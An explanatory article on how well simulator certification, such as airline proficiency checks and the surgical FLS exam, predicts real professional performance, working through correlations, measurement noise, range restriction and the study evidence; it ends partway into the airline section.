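# Simulator certification and how well it predicts professional judgment in real work

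## Simulator certificates and how their predictive power is measured

Simulator certification is a formal pass, earned wholly or partly in a simulator, that counts towards permission to do real work. Airline pilots take such tests throughout their careers, in replicas of the cockpits they fly. Surgeons training in the United States must show that they can cut, tie and stitch inside a training box before they can sit the national board's examinations. Both tests are useful only if performance in the simulator helps predict performance on real flights and operations. Developers of AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks on computer systems with little supervision, use similar tests and also face the question of whether the results predict performance in real work.

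People who argue about these tests often conflate three claims: that practice in a simulator improves real work, that simulator scores predict real work, and that passing a simulator test justifies authority, meaning permission to act on real people or systems without someone else approving each act. Evidence for one claim does not necessarily support the other two.

Simulators let examiners test situations that would be too dangerous to create in real work, such as an engine fire on a passenger flight or a cut artery in a patient. They also make it possible to give every candidate the same test. Cook and Hatala (2016), in *Validation of educational assessments*, add that examiners can choose conditions that are rare, risky for patients or emotionally hard. The drawback is that the score is only a stand-in for what people want to know, such as how well a surgeon operates on patients rather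 than on foam and rubber.

### What pilots must pass

A checkride is a formal test of a pilot's flying, and airlines now hold most of them in simulators. The traditional version in the US rules (Electronic Code of Federal Regulations, eCFR) is the "proficiency check". A captain needs one every 12 months and must also have completed either a check or an approved simulator course within the past six months. Co-pilots can meet the recurring requirement with simulator courses alone.

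In the check, the pilot performs a list of manoeuvres. During takeoff, the most critical engine fails just after the aircraft reaches the speed at which it can no longer stop on the runway. The pilot also flies an instrument approach by hand with one engine out, abandons a landing about 50 feet above the runway, and lands a twin-engined aircraft on one engine. The examiner then adds as many emergencies (fire, smoke, loss of cabin pressure) as seem necessary to show that the pilot knows the procedures. If the pilot botches a manoeuvre, the examiner may give extra training on the spot and have the pilot try again. A pilot who still cannot do it may not fly for the airline until they pass a new check.

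The examiner is usually a check pilot, an experienced pilot whom the US regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), has approved to evaluate other pilots. The FAA's *Removal of Check Pilot Medical Certificate Requirement* (2024) describes the job as ensuring that pilots meet the standard before they leave training and continue to meet it in service.

Airlines may choose a different system, set out in the eCFR's *Advanced Qualification Program*. Its central test is the Line Operational Evaluation (LOE), in which a full crew flies a complete flight in a simulator and examiners grade technique, teamwork and decisions. The FAA's guidance circular *Advanced Qualification Program* (2017) attributes most accidents to errors of judgment, communication and coordination that build up over the course of a flight. A test divided into separate manoeuvres doesn't let errors build up in this way.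 This is a reason to test crews on a complete flight, but it doesn't establish whether LOE grades predict anything better than manoeuvre grades do.

The same programme includes a "First Look", in which examiners grade chosen tasks before the pilot has had any briefing or practice on them in that training session. Its official purpose is to catch skills that fade between sessions. It also records how the pilot did the first time, which a manoeuvre check with on-the-spot retraining can hide.

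In a line check, an examiner assesses a pilot on the line, meaning during one of the airline's ordinary flights with passengers or cargo. The eCFR requires every captain to have one within each 12 months, over a typical part of the airline's routes. With FAA approval, airlines in the alternative programme may use unannounced line checks instead. Each captain must then have at least one every 24 months, and the airline must carry out at least half as many checks each year as it has captains.

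Under Appendix H of the airline rules, which CustomsMobile reproduces, airlines may use the top two grades of simulator for all pilot training and checking except supervised experience on the line, the line check and the walk-round inspection of the aircraft. The regulator does not treat a simulator pass as enough by itself, so pilots gain authority in stages. According to the eCFR, when a co-pilot has fewer than 100 hours in that role on the aircraft type, the captain must make every take-off and landing in poor visibility, on a wet or snowy runway, or in a crosswind above 15 knots, unless the captain is also a check pilot. A new captain at a US airline generally needs 1,000 hours of earlier airline or comparable experience.

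### What surgeons must pass

The best-known simulator certificate in surgery is the Fundamentals of Laparoscopic Surgery (FLS). In laparoscopic, or keyhole, surgery, the surgeon operates through small cuts with long instruments while watching a camera image on a screen. The Society of American Gastrointestinal and Endoscopic Surgeons (SAGES) developed the examination and now offers it jointly with the American College of Surgeons.

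The examination has two parts, and a candidate must pass both. The SAGES *Bulletin of Information* (2014) describes the first as a 90-minute multiple-choice test, taken on a computer, that puts as much weight as possible on clinical judgment and decisions during an operation. The second takes 30 to 45 minutes and consists of five exercises in a box fitted with a camera and real instruments. Trained proctors score each exercise on time and accuracy, and the exercises count equally. The simulator therefore tests manual skill, leaving judgment to the multiple-choice test.

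The exercises are quite abstract. None of them imitates a particular operation. The SAGES's *Technical Skills Proficiency-Based Training Curriculum* (2014) gives targets for trainees who are practising for the test:

| Exercise | What the trainee does | Training target |
|---|---|---|
| Peg transfer | Moves six rubber objects on a peg board with two grasping instruments | 48 seconds, nothing dropped out of view |
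| Precision cutting | Cuts a marked circle out of gauze | 98 seconds, every cut between two printed lines |
| Ligating loop | Tightens a ready-made loop around a foam appendage | 53 seconds, within 1 mm of the mark |
| Extracorporeal knot | Stitches a slit in a rubber drain, ties the knot outside the box and pushes it down | 136 seconds, within 1 mm of the dots |
| Intracorporeal knot | Makes the same stitch and ties it inside the box | 112 seconds, within 1 mm of the dots |

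These are targets for practice rather than pass marks. The committee based them on only two experts, who did each task five times, but complete novices in later trials at several institutions reached them in about ten hours on average.

General surgeons in the United States need an FLS certificate to be certified by the American Board of Surgery. The board requires them to pass a written examination of about 300 questions, the Qualifying Examination, and then an oral one. Under the 2026 rules in the board's *General Surgery Qualifying Examination*, applicants must upload an FLS certificate when they apply for the written examination. FLS certificates now expire after ten years, but applicants may submit an expired one. In *American Board of Surgery Update*, a talk to residency administrators in May 2026, Jalbert-Gerkens said that residents should preferably earn the certificate by their second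 year, and that programmes should not treat it as something to tick off at the end.

FLS is also one requirement among many. The American Board of Surgery's *Booklet of Information* (2025) requires five years of residency, at least 850 operations, and a programme director's statement that the applicant has the necessary knowledge, judgment and technical skill. From the 2028 examination, applicants must also submit a profile built from assessments that supervisors make during daily clinical work. Even when applicants meet all these requirements, the board leaves the decision about who may operate to local bodies, which it advises to consider training, experience, patient outcomes and certification together. Passing FLS therefore helps an applicant qualify for an examination, and a hospital decides several steps later whether that person may operate.

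### Training that helps and scores that predict

The criterion is the real-world performance that a test is meant to predict. The choice of criterion matters. For a pilot, it might be the grade on a line check or the record of hundreds of ordinary flights. For a surgeon, it might be an expert's rating of a filmed operation or the number of patients with complications. Predictive validity is how closely test scores track later performance on the criterion. Transfer of training is the improvement in real work that simulator practice causes.

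Performance includes at least technical skill and judgment, and a test can predict one without predicting the other. Technical skill means carrying out a known action correctly. Judgment means working out what the situation is and choosing what to do, including when to stop or ask for help. When an engine fails after take-off, for example, a pilot needs technical skill to keep the aircraft straight and complete the checklist, and judgment to decide whether to turn back at once with full tanks or make for a longer runway further off.

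Transfer, the improvement in real work that comes from training, is easy to confuse with predictive validity, which is how well scores predict performance in that work. The FLS Program's *FLS Information Bulletin* states an expectation about transfer, that surgeons who master the curriculum will operate with more skill, more safely and with fewer complications than before. A trial could confirm this without showing whether the surgeons with the best FLS scores are also the best in the operating room.

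In an invented trial, four trainees practise in a simulator and four do not, and then all eight perform the same operation while observers count errors. The four without practice make 9, 11, 11 and 9 errors, an average of 10. The four who practised make 5, 7, 7 and 5, an average of 6. With more trainees and random assignment, this difference would be good evidence of transfer. The final simulator scores of the four who practised are, in the same order, 60, 70, 80 and 90. The correlation between their scores and errors is zero, because the lowest and highest scorers make five errors each and the middle two make seven each.

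Practice may have taught all four trainees the one skill that mattered, steering instruments while looking at a screen, and the remaining differences in their scores may reflect how quickly they handle pegs and gauze. A test can also predict surgical performance even if practising on it improves nobody's operating, for example if it picks out people with steady hands, who do better both in the simulator and in surgery. A training trial compares groups, so it can't measure how well scores predict the order of people within a group. That requires a study that follows individuals from their test scores to their real work.

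A test can predict performance well and still be a poor basis for a particular decision, such as whether to let a candidate do the real work. Drawing on the work of Michael Kane, Cook and Hatala describe four inferences between watching a performance and acting on it: that the score captures what the candidate did, that it would hold across other test tasks, that it carries over to real life, and that it is a sound basis for the decision. Predictive validity concerns the third inference. To illustrate the fourth, they use the blood test for prostate-specific antigen, which is reliable and strongly associated with prostate cancer. Doctors have largely stopped recommending it for screening because it leads to needless biopsies and because treating what it finds often does not help.

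They also warn that "validated" means only that somebody has collected evidence, without specifying whether it was favourable or which people and use it covers. A 2013 review they cite found more than 400 studies of simulation-based tests in the health professions, with serious and frequent shortcomings in the evidence.

In aviation, predictive power is hard to assess partly because the airlines, which are best placed to measure it, have had reasons not to publish their data. Airlines in the alternative programme must collect performance data that show whether their training and testing work, but federal regulations (eCFR) let them ask the FAA to keep commercially sensitive data confidential. Carretta and Ree (2000), in *Pilot Selection Methods*, noted that American airlines had reported few selection studies, and thought legal liability and competition were the most likely reasons.

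### What a correlation means

Studies usually report predictive validity as a correlation coefficient, r. To calculate it, a researcher works out how many standard deviations (a measure of spread) each person's test score and criterion score lie above or below the group average, multiplies the two numbers for each person, and averages the products. An r of 1 means that the test scores and the measure of real work fall exactly on a rising straight line when plotted against each other, and 0 means that they have no straight-line relation.

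Few people have any feeling for what a value such as 0.51 amounts to. It helps to turn it into a chance. Suppose someone has scored above the median on the test, so in the better half. How likely is that person to be in the better half in real work? If both sets of scores follow the normal, bell-shaped distribution, the answer is

chance = 1/2 + arcsin(r)/π

The formula comes from modeling real performance as r·x + √(1 − r²)·e, where x is the test score and e is everything the test misses. If scores are normal and each person is plotted at the point (x, e), the cloud of points is round, so the share of people in any wedge depends only on the wedge's angle. People above the median on the test fill a half-circle, or 180 degrees. Those who are also above the median in real work fill a wedge of 90 degrees plus the angle whose sine is r.

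For r = 0.51, that angle is about 30.7 degrees, so the wedge is 120.7 degrees, or 67% of 180. This means that out of 100 people who did better than the median on the test, about 67 will do better than the median in real work and 33 will not, even though researchers in this field would call the correlation respectable. For r = 0.24 the figure is 58%, compared with 50% for a coin toss. Both values of r appear again in the discussion of the pooled surgical studies.

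The conversion deals only with the top and bottom halves of a group, but a certifying body worries about the few worst performers, and r alone is not enough to count false passes. The correlation also reflects only how people rank against one another. If every surgeon in a study made ten more errors per operation, it would not change. A high r can show that a test ranks surgeons well, but not whether even the best of them is good enough to operate.

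### Noisy measurements

Observed correlations are usually too low, because neither the test nor the criterion measures people perfectly. The term for this is reliability: roughly, the correlation researchers would get if they measured the same people twice with equivalent tests. A single line check may fall on a calm day with nothing to decide. A single operation may involve an easy patient. The standard formula is

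observed r = true r × √(reliability of the test × reliability of the criterion)

If a simulator test has a reliability of 0.90 and a real-work rating based on one occasion has a reliability of 0.40, the observed correlation between them will be the true correlation multiplied by 0.60, the square root of 0.90 × 0.40. A true correlation of 0.50 will then appear as 0.30, and even a perfect correlation will appear as no more than 0.60.

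The criterion, meaning the measure of performance in real work, tends to be the weakest part of these comparisons because patients and weather vary. A simulator test uses the same pegs and thread for everyone, and *FLS assessment of competency using simulated laparoscopic tasks* (2008) reports that the manual part of the FLS examination meets accepted standards of reliability.

Running the formula backwards to estimate the "true" correlation is legitimate for some purposes, but an examiner has to decide on the observed score, which includes measurement error. For certification, it is fairer to correct only for noise in the criterion, which in this example gives 0.30/√0.40, or 0.47, rather than 0.50. The larger danger is that researchers may guess the reliability figures on which the correction depends. If a researcher assumes that the criterion's reliability is 0.20 when it is really 0.40,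 the full correction turns the same observed 0.30 into 0.71.

### Studying only the people who passed

The other common distortion is range restriction, which weakens a correlation when researchers study only people with similar scores, such as those who passed. If researchers studied only professional basketball players, height would look nearly useless for predicting success because all the players are tall.

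The size of the effect follows from simple assumptions. Suppose that among certified pilots the correlation is 0.20, and that their scores spread half as widely as the scores of all candidates. Call the certified pilots' spread 1, on the test and in real work alike. An extra unit of test score then goes with 0.20 extra units of performance, and the test leaves 1 − 0.20² = 0.96 of the variance in performance unexplained (variance is the square of the standard deviation). Among all candidates the test scores spread twice as widely, so the part of performance that follows the test has a standard deviation of 0.40 and a variance of 0.16. The unexplained part is still 0.96. The total is 1.12, and the correlation among all candidates is 0.40/√1.12, or about 0.38. In general, with u for the ratio of the wide spread to the narrow one,

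r among all candidates = u·r / √(1 − r² + u²·r²)

In terms of halves, the correction moves the chance from 56% to 62%.

How much a test restricts the range depends on how many people it turns away. If the correlation among all candidates is 0.50 and the test admits only the top half, the correlation among those admitted drops to 0.33. If the test turns away only the bottom tenth, the correlation drops only to 0.44. For an easy test, most of the narrowing has probably happened earlier. Carretta and Ree describe pilot selection as a series of stages, and cite a count of nine barriers just to enter US Air Force pilot training. Most people who would have done very badly on an airline checkride never get far enough to take one. These stages select on many traits at once, so the simple formula only approximates their effect.

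The correction is also valid only if the relationship between score and performance stays linear below the pass mark, with the same scatter. Hardly anyone can check this in aviation, because an airline may not let a pilot who has failed carry passengers, so the corrected figure relies on estimates for flights that never took place. It is easier to check in surgery, where residents operate under supervision throughout their training. The American Board of Surgery expects 250 operations by the start of the third year, whatever the resident's FLS score at the time, so researchers can observe low scorers at work.

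The two distortions are linked, because reliability is typically lower in groups of similar people, as Cook and Hatala note. For example, if error makes up 0.10 of a total variance of 1, reliability is 0.90. If the standard deviation of scores is halved, total variance falls to 0.25 but the error stays at 0.10, so reliability drops to 0.60. A study of certified professionals can therefore report a low correlation for a test that works tolerably well across a wider group, or for a test that is no good. Readers cannot tell which from the correlation alone. Since both corrections raise r, it is sensible to ask for the uncorrected figure first.

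### When everyone passes

A certificate records only pass or fail, so it loses most of the information in the underlying score. If that score correlates 0.50 with real work and 90% of candidates pass, the correlation between passing and real work is about 0.29. If 98% pass, it is about 0.17. If everyone passes, no correlation can be calculated because the result does not vary. This matters for airline checks, where pass rates are high.

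It matters for FLS as well. The SAGES training curriculum has an explicit goal of a 100% pass rate on the manual test, and all the trainees who followed it passed. That is a success for teaching, since everybody ought to reach the standard if it is worth reaching. But the better the teaching works, the less a hospital can learn from a pass about which of two certified surgeons to trust with a difficult case. Differences in the underlying times and errors may well remain, and those could still predict something. But the hospital won't find them in the public registry of certificate holders, which according to SAGES lists neither scores nor whether a surgeon needed more than one attempt.

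## Simulated surgery scores and performance in the operating room

Hospitals may never see the scores behind a surgical certificate, but researchers have compared such scores with how the same people treat patients. The broadest summary is a meta-analysis, a study that pools earlier results. It covers research up to February 2013 and includes 33 studies that linked health professionals' simulator scores to their work with patients. The studies had 1,203 participants in total, an average of about 36 each. Doctors in training took part in 24 of the studies and practising doctors in only eight.

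The pooled correlations get lower as the performance measures move from clinicians' actions towards patients' outcomes. For each correlation, the last column of the table shows the chance that someone in the better half on the test is also in the better half at work, calculated with the formula given earlier.

| Criterion | Studies | Pooled r | 95% interval | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinician's behaviour at work | 27 | 0.51 | 0.38 to 0.62 | 67% |
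| Time taken | 7 | 0.44 | 0.15 to 0.66 | 65% |
| Patient outcomes | 5 | 0.24 | −0.02 to 0.47 | 58% |

The 95% interval is the range of true correlations that fit the data reasonably well. For patient outcomes it includes zero, so these five studies can't rule out that simulator scores are unrelated to how patients fare.

Some weakening is to be expected from arithmetic alone. Suppose that whatever the simulator measures reaches the patient only through the way the surgeon operates. Then

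r(score, outcome) = r(score, operating) × r(operating, outcome)

If the first term on the right is 0.51, the second must be 0.47 to give an overall correlation of 0.24. That would be high, since recovery also depends on how ill the patient was, the anaesthetist, the ward staff and luck. The true correlation for patient outcomes may well be below 0.24.

Complication rates are also a noisy measure of an individual surgeon's skill. Suppose a group of surgeons had true complication rates averaging 10%, with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points. Over 20 operations, chance would typically move a surgeon's observed rate by about 7 points, more than twice the real spread. Even a perfect test of surgical skill would then correlate only about 0.41 with the observed rates. With 200 operations per surgeon, the maximum correlation would rise to about 0.82. Many studies of residents (doctors in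 specialist training) follow each person for a single operation.

According to the meta-analysis, the best-supported simulator tests may replace assessments at work for some procedural skills. That seems generous for deciding who may operate, because with a correlation of 0.51, a third of those who score in the top half on the simulator would still perform in the bottom half at work.

No newer meta-analysis appears to have replaced these figures, and later reviews report inconsistent results. *Use of virtual reality simulation in surgical training* (2021) covers 26 studies and reports mixed findings on prediction. In urology, *Effectiveness of Simulation-Based Training in Urology* describes one study in which simulator performance predicted how well surgeons joined the bladder to the urethra after removing a prostate, and another in which simulator scores were not significantly related to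 performance in kidney operations on pigs. For robotic removal of the womb, *Determining the metrics of competence in robotic hysterectomy* cites a study that found only a limited correlation between simulator scores and expert ratings of the operation.

### Scores and rated gallbladder operations

The highest correlations come from the box exercises that became the manual part of FLS. In *Proving the Value of Simulation in Laparoscopic Surgery*, Fried, Feldman and colleagues (2004) tested 19 people in the box and in the operating room within two weeks. Two trained observers, who did not know the box scores, watched each person free a patient's gallbladder from the liver. They rated the work on five scales, including depth perception, use of both hands and handling of tissue. The correlation between box scores and ratings was 0.81. It was 0.77 in a later study of 40 people who took the test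 and performed the operation within the same six months.

The later study also looked for a pass mark. A box score of 70 identified 91% of the people who operated at the level of experienced surgeons, and correctly excluded 86% of the rest. The share of those passing who can operate at that level also depends on who takes the test. Suppose 100 junior residents take it and only ten of them can operate at that level. About nine of the ten would pass, and so would about 13 of the other 90, so most of those who passed would be below that level. The researchers also chose the pass mark to fit the same 40 people, so it would probably be less accurate with new ones.

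Both samples ran from junior residents to experienced surgeons, and a mixed group like this flatters a test. It is range restriction in reverse.

In a University of Manitoba thesis, *Do fundamentals of laparoscopic surgery (FLS) and LapVR evaluation metrics predict intra-operative performance?*, Steigerwald had 26 residents do four of the five FLS exercises in a box, five similar exercises on a virtual-reality machine called the LapVR, and a keyhole gallbladder removal on a patient. A staff surgeon rated each operation on the Global Operative Assessment of Laparoscopic Skills (GOALS), which is close to the scale Fried's team used, and the Objective Structured Assessment of Technical Skills (OSATS), which also covers open surgery. Box scores explained 39% of the variance in GOALS ratings (a correlation of 0.62) and 42% of the variance in OSATS ratings (a correlation of 0.64).

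Sixteen of the residents were juniors, who had performed about five keyhole operations each, and the other ten were seniors, who had performed about 150 each. The seniors did much better in the box and in the operating room. Among the juniors, box scores explained less than 1% of the variance in ratings. Among the seniors, they explained about a third, though with only ten people this result could easily be due to chance.

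The averages and spreads that Steigerwald reports make it possible to work out how much of the 0.62 comes from the gap between the two groups. About 42% of the variance in box scores, and 77% of the variance in GOALS ratings, is simply the difference between juniors and seniors. If the box had revealed nothing at all about differences within either group, the correlation across all 26 residents would still have been

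√(0.42 × 0.77) = 0.57

Nearly all of the headline correlation could therefore come from knowing who was senior, which any hospital can find out without a simulator.

The box scores still have some value. They helped to predict the ratings even after Fried and colleagues took training level into account, and the same was true in the study of 40 people. The Manitoba juniors were also at a disadvantage, because an average of 149 days separated their simulator sessions from their operation, compared with three days for the seniors. Nine of the 26 residents operated before they took the simulator tests, so their scores could not have predicted their performance in the literal sense.

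The same group then studied beginners on their own. In *The Fundamentals of Laparoscopic Surgery and LapVR evaluation metrics may not correlate*, Steigerwald, Park and colleagues (2015) had 14 first-year residents remove gallbladders from live pigs. Since there was no human patient to protect, no supervisor took over when a resident struggled. The surgeon who rated each operation did not know the simulator scores. Box scores explained none of the variance in the ratings, and none of the virtual-reality exercises was significantly related to the ratings either. With only 14 residents, the true correlation could still be about 0.5, but 0.8 would be very hard to reconcile with this result.

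Steigerwald and colleagues advise caution about using short simulator tests to select trainees, and the advice seems right. There is good evidence that FLS scores separate beginners from experienced surgeons, but little evidence that they can rank people of similar experience, such as two newly qualified surgeons.

### What physical realism adds

Of the two simulators in Manitoba, the box cost about $2,000 and the virtual-reality machine between $80,000 and $120,000. Scores on all four box exercises were significantly related to both operating-room ratings, GOALS and OSATS. On the virtual-reality machine, only scores for placing clips and tying knots were significantly related to GOALS, and only those two and cutting were significantly related to OSATS.

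The machine's peg exercise did especially badly. Its four measurements per person together explained about 10% of the variance in GOALS ratings, less than the 16% (4/25) expected from four random numbers per person in a group of 26. But another of the machine's measurements, the time a resident took to place clips, explained 40%, about as much as the entire box score. The box was more consistent and had an established overall score, which the machine lacked.

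One plausible reason the box did better is that it feels realistic to work in, though it looks nothing like the inside of a patient. Surgeons use their ordinary instruments in it, and real thread slips and tangles. Fried and colleagues made this argument in 2004, when most virtual-reality systems gave no sense of touch and simulated thread behaved unrealistically. Steigerwald adds that trainees often dislike virtual-reality machines and may make little effort on them, in which case their scores would not reflect their ability.

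To match the box, Steigerwald used the machine's beginner exercises, in which residents moved virtual pegs and cut virtual gauze. The study left out the machine's main advantage, which is that it can simulate a whole operation with adjustable difficulty. The results are therefore evidence that computer graphics do not improve a test of basic hand skills, but they do not show whether a realistic simulation of a complete operation predicts performance better. In a complete operation, a candidate can misread the anatomy or decide to stop, which the peg exercises do not allow.

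More detailed measurement doesn't seem to help much either. *Simulator motion analysis metrics do not add to FLS score* covers 17 surgeons. A simulator measured how smoothly and how far their instruments moved, but adding these measurements to the FLS score did not improve the prediction of how well they operated.

For training, the gap between expensive and cheap simulators is also small. *Effectiveness and implementation of simulation training in obstetric and gynecological surgery education*, a 2026 meta-analysis, compares simulator practice with conventional teaching. Virtual reality raised scores on standard skill scales by 0.89 standard deviations and box trainers raised them by 0.71, a difference that could easily be due to chance. These results measure how much people learn, not how well their simulator scores predict performance in the operating room, but they also give little reason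 to pay for realism when teaching basic technique.

### Examinations that simulate whole operations

Some examiners now test simulated operations as well as basic exercises such as moving pegs. The American Board of Colon and Rectal Surgery uses a simulated operating examination with several stations. In Ireland, Toale, Morris and colleagues piloted a similar examination for general surgery (*Development and validation of a simulation-based assessment of operative competence*, 2024). Thirteen trainees rotated through eight 15-minute stations, which combined virtual reality with models that included animal tissue. Consultant surgeons scored them on tasks that included removing an appendix, repairing a hernia and dealing with an injured liver. The stated aim was to find out whether someone has enough skill to operate safely and independently.

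All seven senior trainees and two of the six juniors passed. Average scores rose with year of training (correlation 0.74). The organisers estimated the cost at €12,985, or about €1,000 per candidate.

Differences between trainees accounted for 38% of the variance in scores, and another 39% came from particular trainees doing unusually well or badly at particular stations. A trainee who did well at one simulated operation could do poorly at the next, in the same building on the same day. Toale and colleagues calculated that six stations would be enough to rank trainees reliably, but that deciding whether someone had reached the required standard would take 14. If skill carries over so imperfectly between simulated operations, a short test of a few tasks can hardly represent a surgeon's whole practice.

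The pilot compared the scores with seniority, as is usual, rather than with the trainees' real operations. Van Nortwick, Lendvay and colleagues (2010) reviewed 83 validation studies of surgical simulators in *Methodologies for establishing validity in surgical simulation studies*. They found that 60% assessed construct validity, which in this field usually means checking that experienced surgeons outscore beginners. Only 5%, about four studies, assessed predictive validity. The average study had 37 participants, and fewer than half of the studies reported how reliable their measurements were.

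Researchers prefer the seniority check, which they can finish in an afternoon without involving patients. But experienced surgeons differ from beginners in many ways, and a test can detect a difference that has no bearing on surgery. For example, a test of how quickly people find their way around the hospital would separate experienced surgeons from new residents quite well.

### Practice that improves operating

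The evidence that simulator training helps is much stronger than the evidence that simulator scores predict performance in the operating room. The classic evidence for training is a randomised trial that Seymour and colleagues published in 2002, the first to show that practice in virtual reality carried over to the operating room. *Transferability of Simulation-Based Training in Laparoscopic Surgeries* (Spiliotis, Spiliotis and Palios, 2020) describes the trial, in which sixteen residents removed a gallbladder from a patient, some after training on a simple virtual-reality system and others without it. The trained residents dissected the gallbladder 29% faster and were less likely to injure it or burn tissue they should have left alone.

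A systematic review of 20 studies, 17 of them randomised, found that people who reached a set standard in a simulator later made fewer errors and earned higher ratings in gallbladder surgery and endoscopy (examination with a camera on a flexible tube). Not every measure improved, and in most of the studies simulator practice was added to ordinary training. Only two studies compared simulator practice alone with practice on patients. Practising on patients worked better for examinations of the lower bowel, while the two methods were equally effective for full colonoscopies.

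Spiliotis and colleagues reviewed 18 randomised trials in keyhole surgery and found none in which simulator-trained people did worse. Two trials of camera handling found no significant difference in the operating room, although in one the trained group had clearly improved on the simulator. In another trial, 20 residents each removed five gallbladders. Those who had followed a structured course with simulator practice did better in the first four operations, but by the fifth the difference was no longer significant. Simulator practice may mainly benefit a surgeon's first patients, which would be valuable even if both groups ended up equally skilled.

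Newer trials have found similar results. *Validation of a synthetic lumbar spinal endoscopy simulator* (2026) studied 40 medical students, half of whom practised on an artificial spine. In real surgery, those who had practised took about 61 seconds to complete their task, compared with 123 for the others, and the supervising surgeon typically had to step in once rather than four or five times.

Effective training can make a simulator score less informative about performance in the operating room. In a randomised trial of FLS practice, trained residents finished with an average simulator score of 95, compared with 61 for untrained residents. The trained group's ratings in the operating room rose by 6.1 points and the untrained group's by 1.8, which is good evidence that the training transferred. But the standard deviation of simulator scores was only 4 in the trained group, compared with 23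 in the untrained group. Ratings in the operating room varied almost as much in the trained group as in the untrained group. If the underlying relationship between simulator score and operating performance were the same in both groups, a correlation of 0.50 among untrained residents would shrink to about 0.10 among trained residents.

In the early FLS studies, Fried and colleagues generally used only each person's first attempt at the exercises, to keep practice from affecting the results. Today's candidates practise until they can pass. Falco, Dunaway and colleagues (2025) write in *We're talking about practice* that programmes now introduce FLS earlier in training, so it serves less clearly as a final test. A correlation based on first attempts by a mixed group may not hold for well-rehearsed candidates who all score close to the top.

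Researchers do not always distinguish transfer from prediction. *Use of virtual reality simulation in surgical training* examines whether skills acquired in a simulator improve operating, which is a question about transfer, but presents the answer under the heading of predictive validity.

Evidence that training benefits patients is scarcer. Meling and Meling (2020), in *The impact of surgical simulation on patient outcomes*, reviewed 19 randomised trials with a median of 22 operators. Thirteen trials found a significant benefit on some measure, most often speed or an expert's rating. Only four of those thirteen recorded what happened to patients after the procedure, and three of these found no effect.

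The exception was a trial of keyhole hernia repair by Zendejas and colleagues, with 50 residents. The trained group took an online course and then practised on a box model until they could complete the task in under two minutes, twice in a row. In the operating room they were faster and made fewer errors. Their patients had fewer complications, such as wound infections and trouble passing urine, and fewer needed to stay overnight. After three months, both groups' patients had similar rates of groin pain and of hernias coming back. A trial with 22 operators will usually miss a modest effect on complications, so the three negative results are weak evidence that training does nothing for patients. One positive trial is also limited evidence that training generally improves patient outcomes.

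### Patients of certified surgeons

*Threefold increased bile duct injury rate is associated with less surgeon experience* (2014) examines the certificate more directly, using insurance records of 53,632 gallbladder removals in the United States from July 2009 to December 2010. The researchers used surgeons' national identification numbers to identify those who held an FLS certificate. They then looked for injuries to the bile duct, which carries bile to the gut. Surgeons fear this complication more than any other in this operation.

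Patients of certified surgeons had a higher injury rate, 0.47% compared with 0.14% for patients of uncertified surgeons. This does not show that FLS makes surgeons dangerous, because the two groups also differed in experience. The certified surgeons had been in practice for about six years on average and the uncertified for about 21, because the requirement was new and had mostly applied to younger surgeons. The certified group also had only eight injuries, so its true rate could plausibly be anywhere between 0.2% and 0.9%.

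The comparison can't isolate the effect of certification, and it is weak evidence on whether FLS scores predict outcomes, because most of the uncertified surgeons had presumably never taken the examination rather than failed it. FLS also has no content aimed specifically at avoiding bile duct injuries, which often begin when a surgeon mistakes one structure for another. Still, in these data any benefit from certification did not make up for some 15 years' difference in experience, which is a reason not to treat the certificate as a guarantee.

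*Ensuring competency* (2013) tested practising surgeons with the FLS examination. Of these surgeons, 33% failed the manual part at first, and 13% failed to earn the certificate. The paper suggests that certification may be needed to ensure that surgeons are competent. But moderate practice brought large improvements, so some of those who failed at first may have been good surgeons who had never done the test's tasks, such as cutting a circle out of gauze within a time limit. To decide between these interpretations, researchers would have to compare patient outcomes for surgeons who passed and surgeons who failed.

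### Rating real operations on film

Keyhole surgery routinely produces a video, so examiners can assess real operations without being in the operating room. *Validity of video-based intraoperative self-assessment by surgical trainees* (Balvardi, 2021) describes a 2013 study in which Birkmeyer and colleagues found that surgeons' technical performance in gastric bypass, an operation for severe obesity, correlated with their patients' rates of complications, repeat operations and readmissions.

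The study concerns the link between operating and outcomes, the second in the chain described earlier, and did not involve simulators. It does not establish that simulator scores predict outcomes, though people sometimes cite it in support of simulator tests, reasoning that scores predict skill and skill predicts outcomes. Even when both of those correlations are positive, the correlation between scores and outcomes may not be. If scores correlate 0.51 with operating, and operating correlates 0.47 with outcomes, the correlation between scores and outcomes could mathematically lie anywhere from −0.52 to nearly 1. Multiplying the two correlations gives 0.24, but this assumes that scores are connected to outcomes only through operating.

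Later video studies mostly agree with Birkmeyer's. Balvardi and co-authors found 11 observational studies, covering eight different operations. Better technique was associated with fewer short-term complications in six of the seven studies that examined them, fewer repeat operations in three of four, and fewer readmissions in only one of four. Long-term results were mixed. None of these studies assigned patients to surgeons at random, so better surgeons may also have worked in better hospitals. Even so, the evidence that technique affects patients' outcomes is considerably stronger than the evidence that simulators can measure the aspects of technique that affect those outcomes.

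Some certifying bodies have acted on this. A British programme required surgeons moving from open to keyhole bowel surgery to pass a video-based assessment. The Japan Society for Endoscopic Surgery also uses videos for its skill qualification. *Clinical impact of Endoscopic Surgical Skill Qualification System (ESSQS)* compares qualified surgeons with others, using national records from 2014 to 2016 for 110,610 patients who had part of the stomach removed and 65,717 who had rectal surgery.

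In the stomach operations, the odds of a leak where the surgeon had rejoined the gut were about 16% lower with a qualified surgeon. The odds of death were 23% lower, but that difference could be due to chance. In rectal surgery, the differences were smaller and could also be due to chance. A separate Japanese study, *Evaluation of the advantage of surgeons certified by the endoscopic surgical skill qualification system*, found fewer severe complications in rectal surgery when a qualified surgeon took part, but no significant difference in five-year survival.

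These results look better than the American ones for FLS, but different kinds of surgeons hold the two certificates. In the American data, certificate holders were mostly younger surgeons. In Japan they are probably more experienced, since applicants must submit videos of real operations. Differences in experience would therefore make FLS look worse than it is and the Japanese qualification look better than it is. The Japanese approach also has a drawback that better rating can't fix, because surgeons must be allowed to operate on a patient before they can submit a video.

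## Airline simulator checks and performance on the line

Airlines should find it easier than hospitals to compare simulator scores with real work. The same pilots take simulator checks and line checks year after year, and recorders log what the aircraft did on the flights in between. Johnson and Goldsmith, who advised several airlines joining the FAA's alternative training system, the Advanced Qualification Program (AQP), write in *A Guide to the Evaluation Aspects of Entering AQP* that an airline's AQP database should hold both kinds of grade. The records carry no names, so an analyst would need a code linking each pilot's grades, but the calculation would then be easy.

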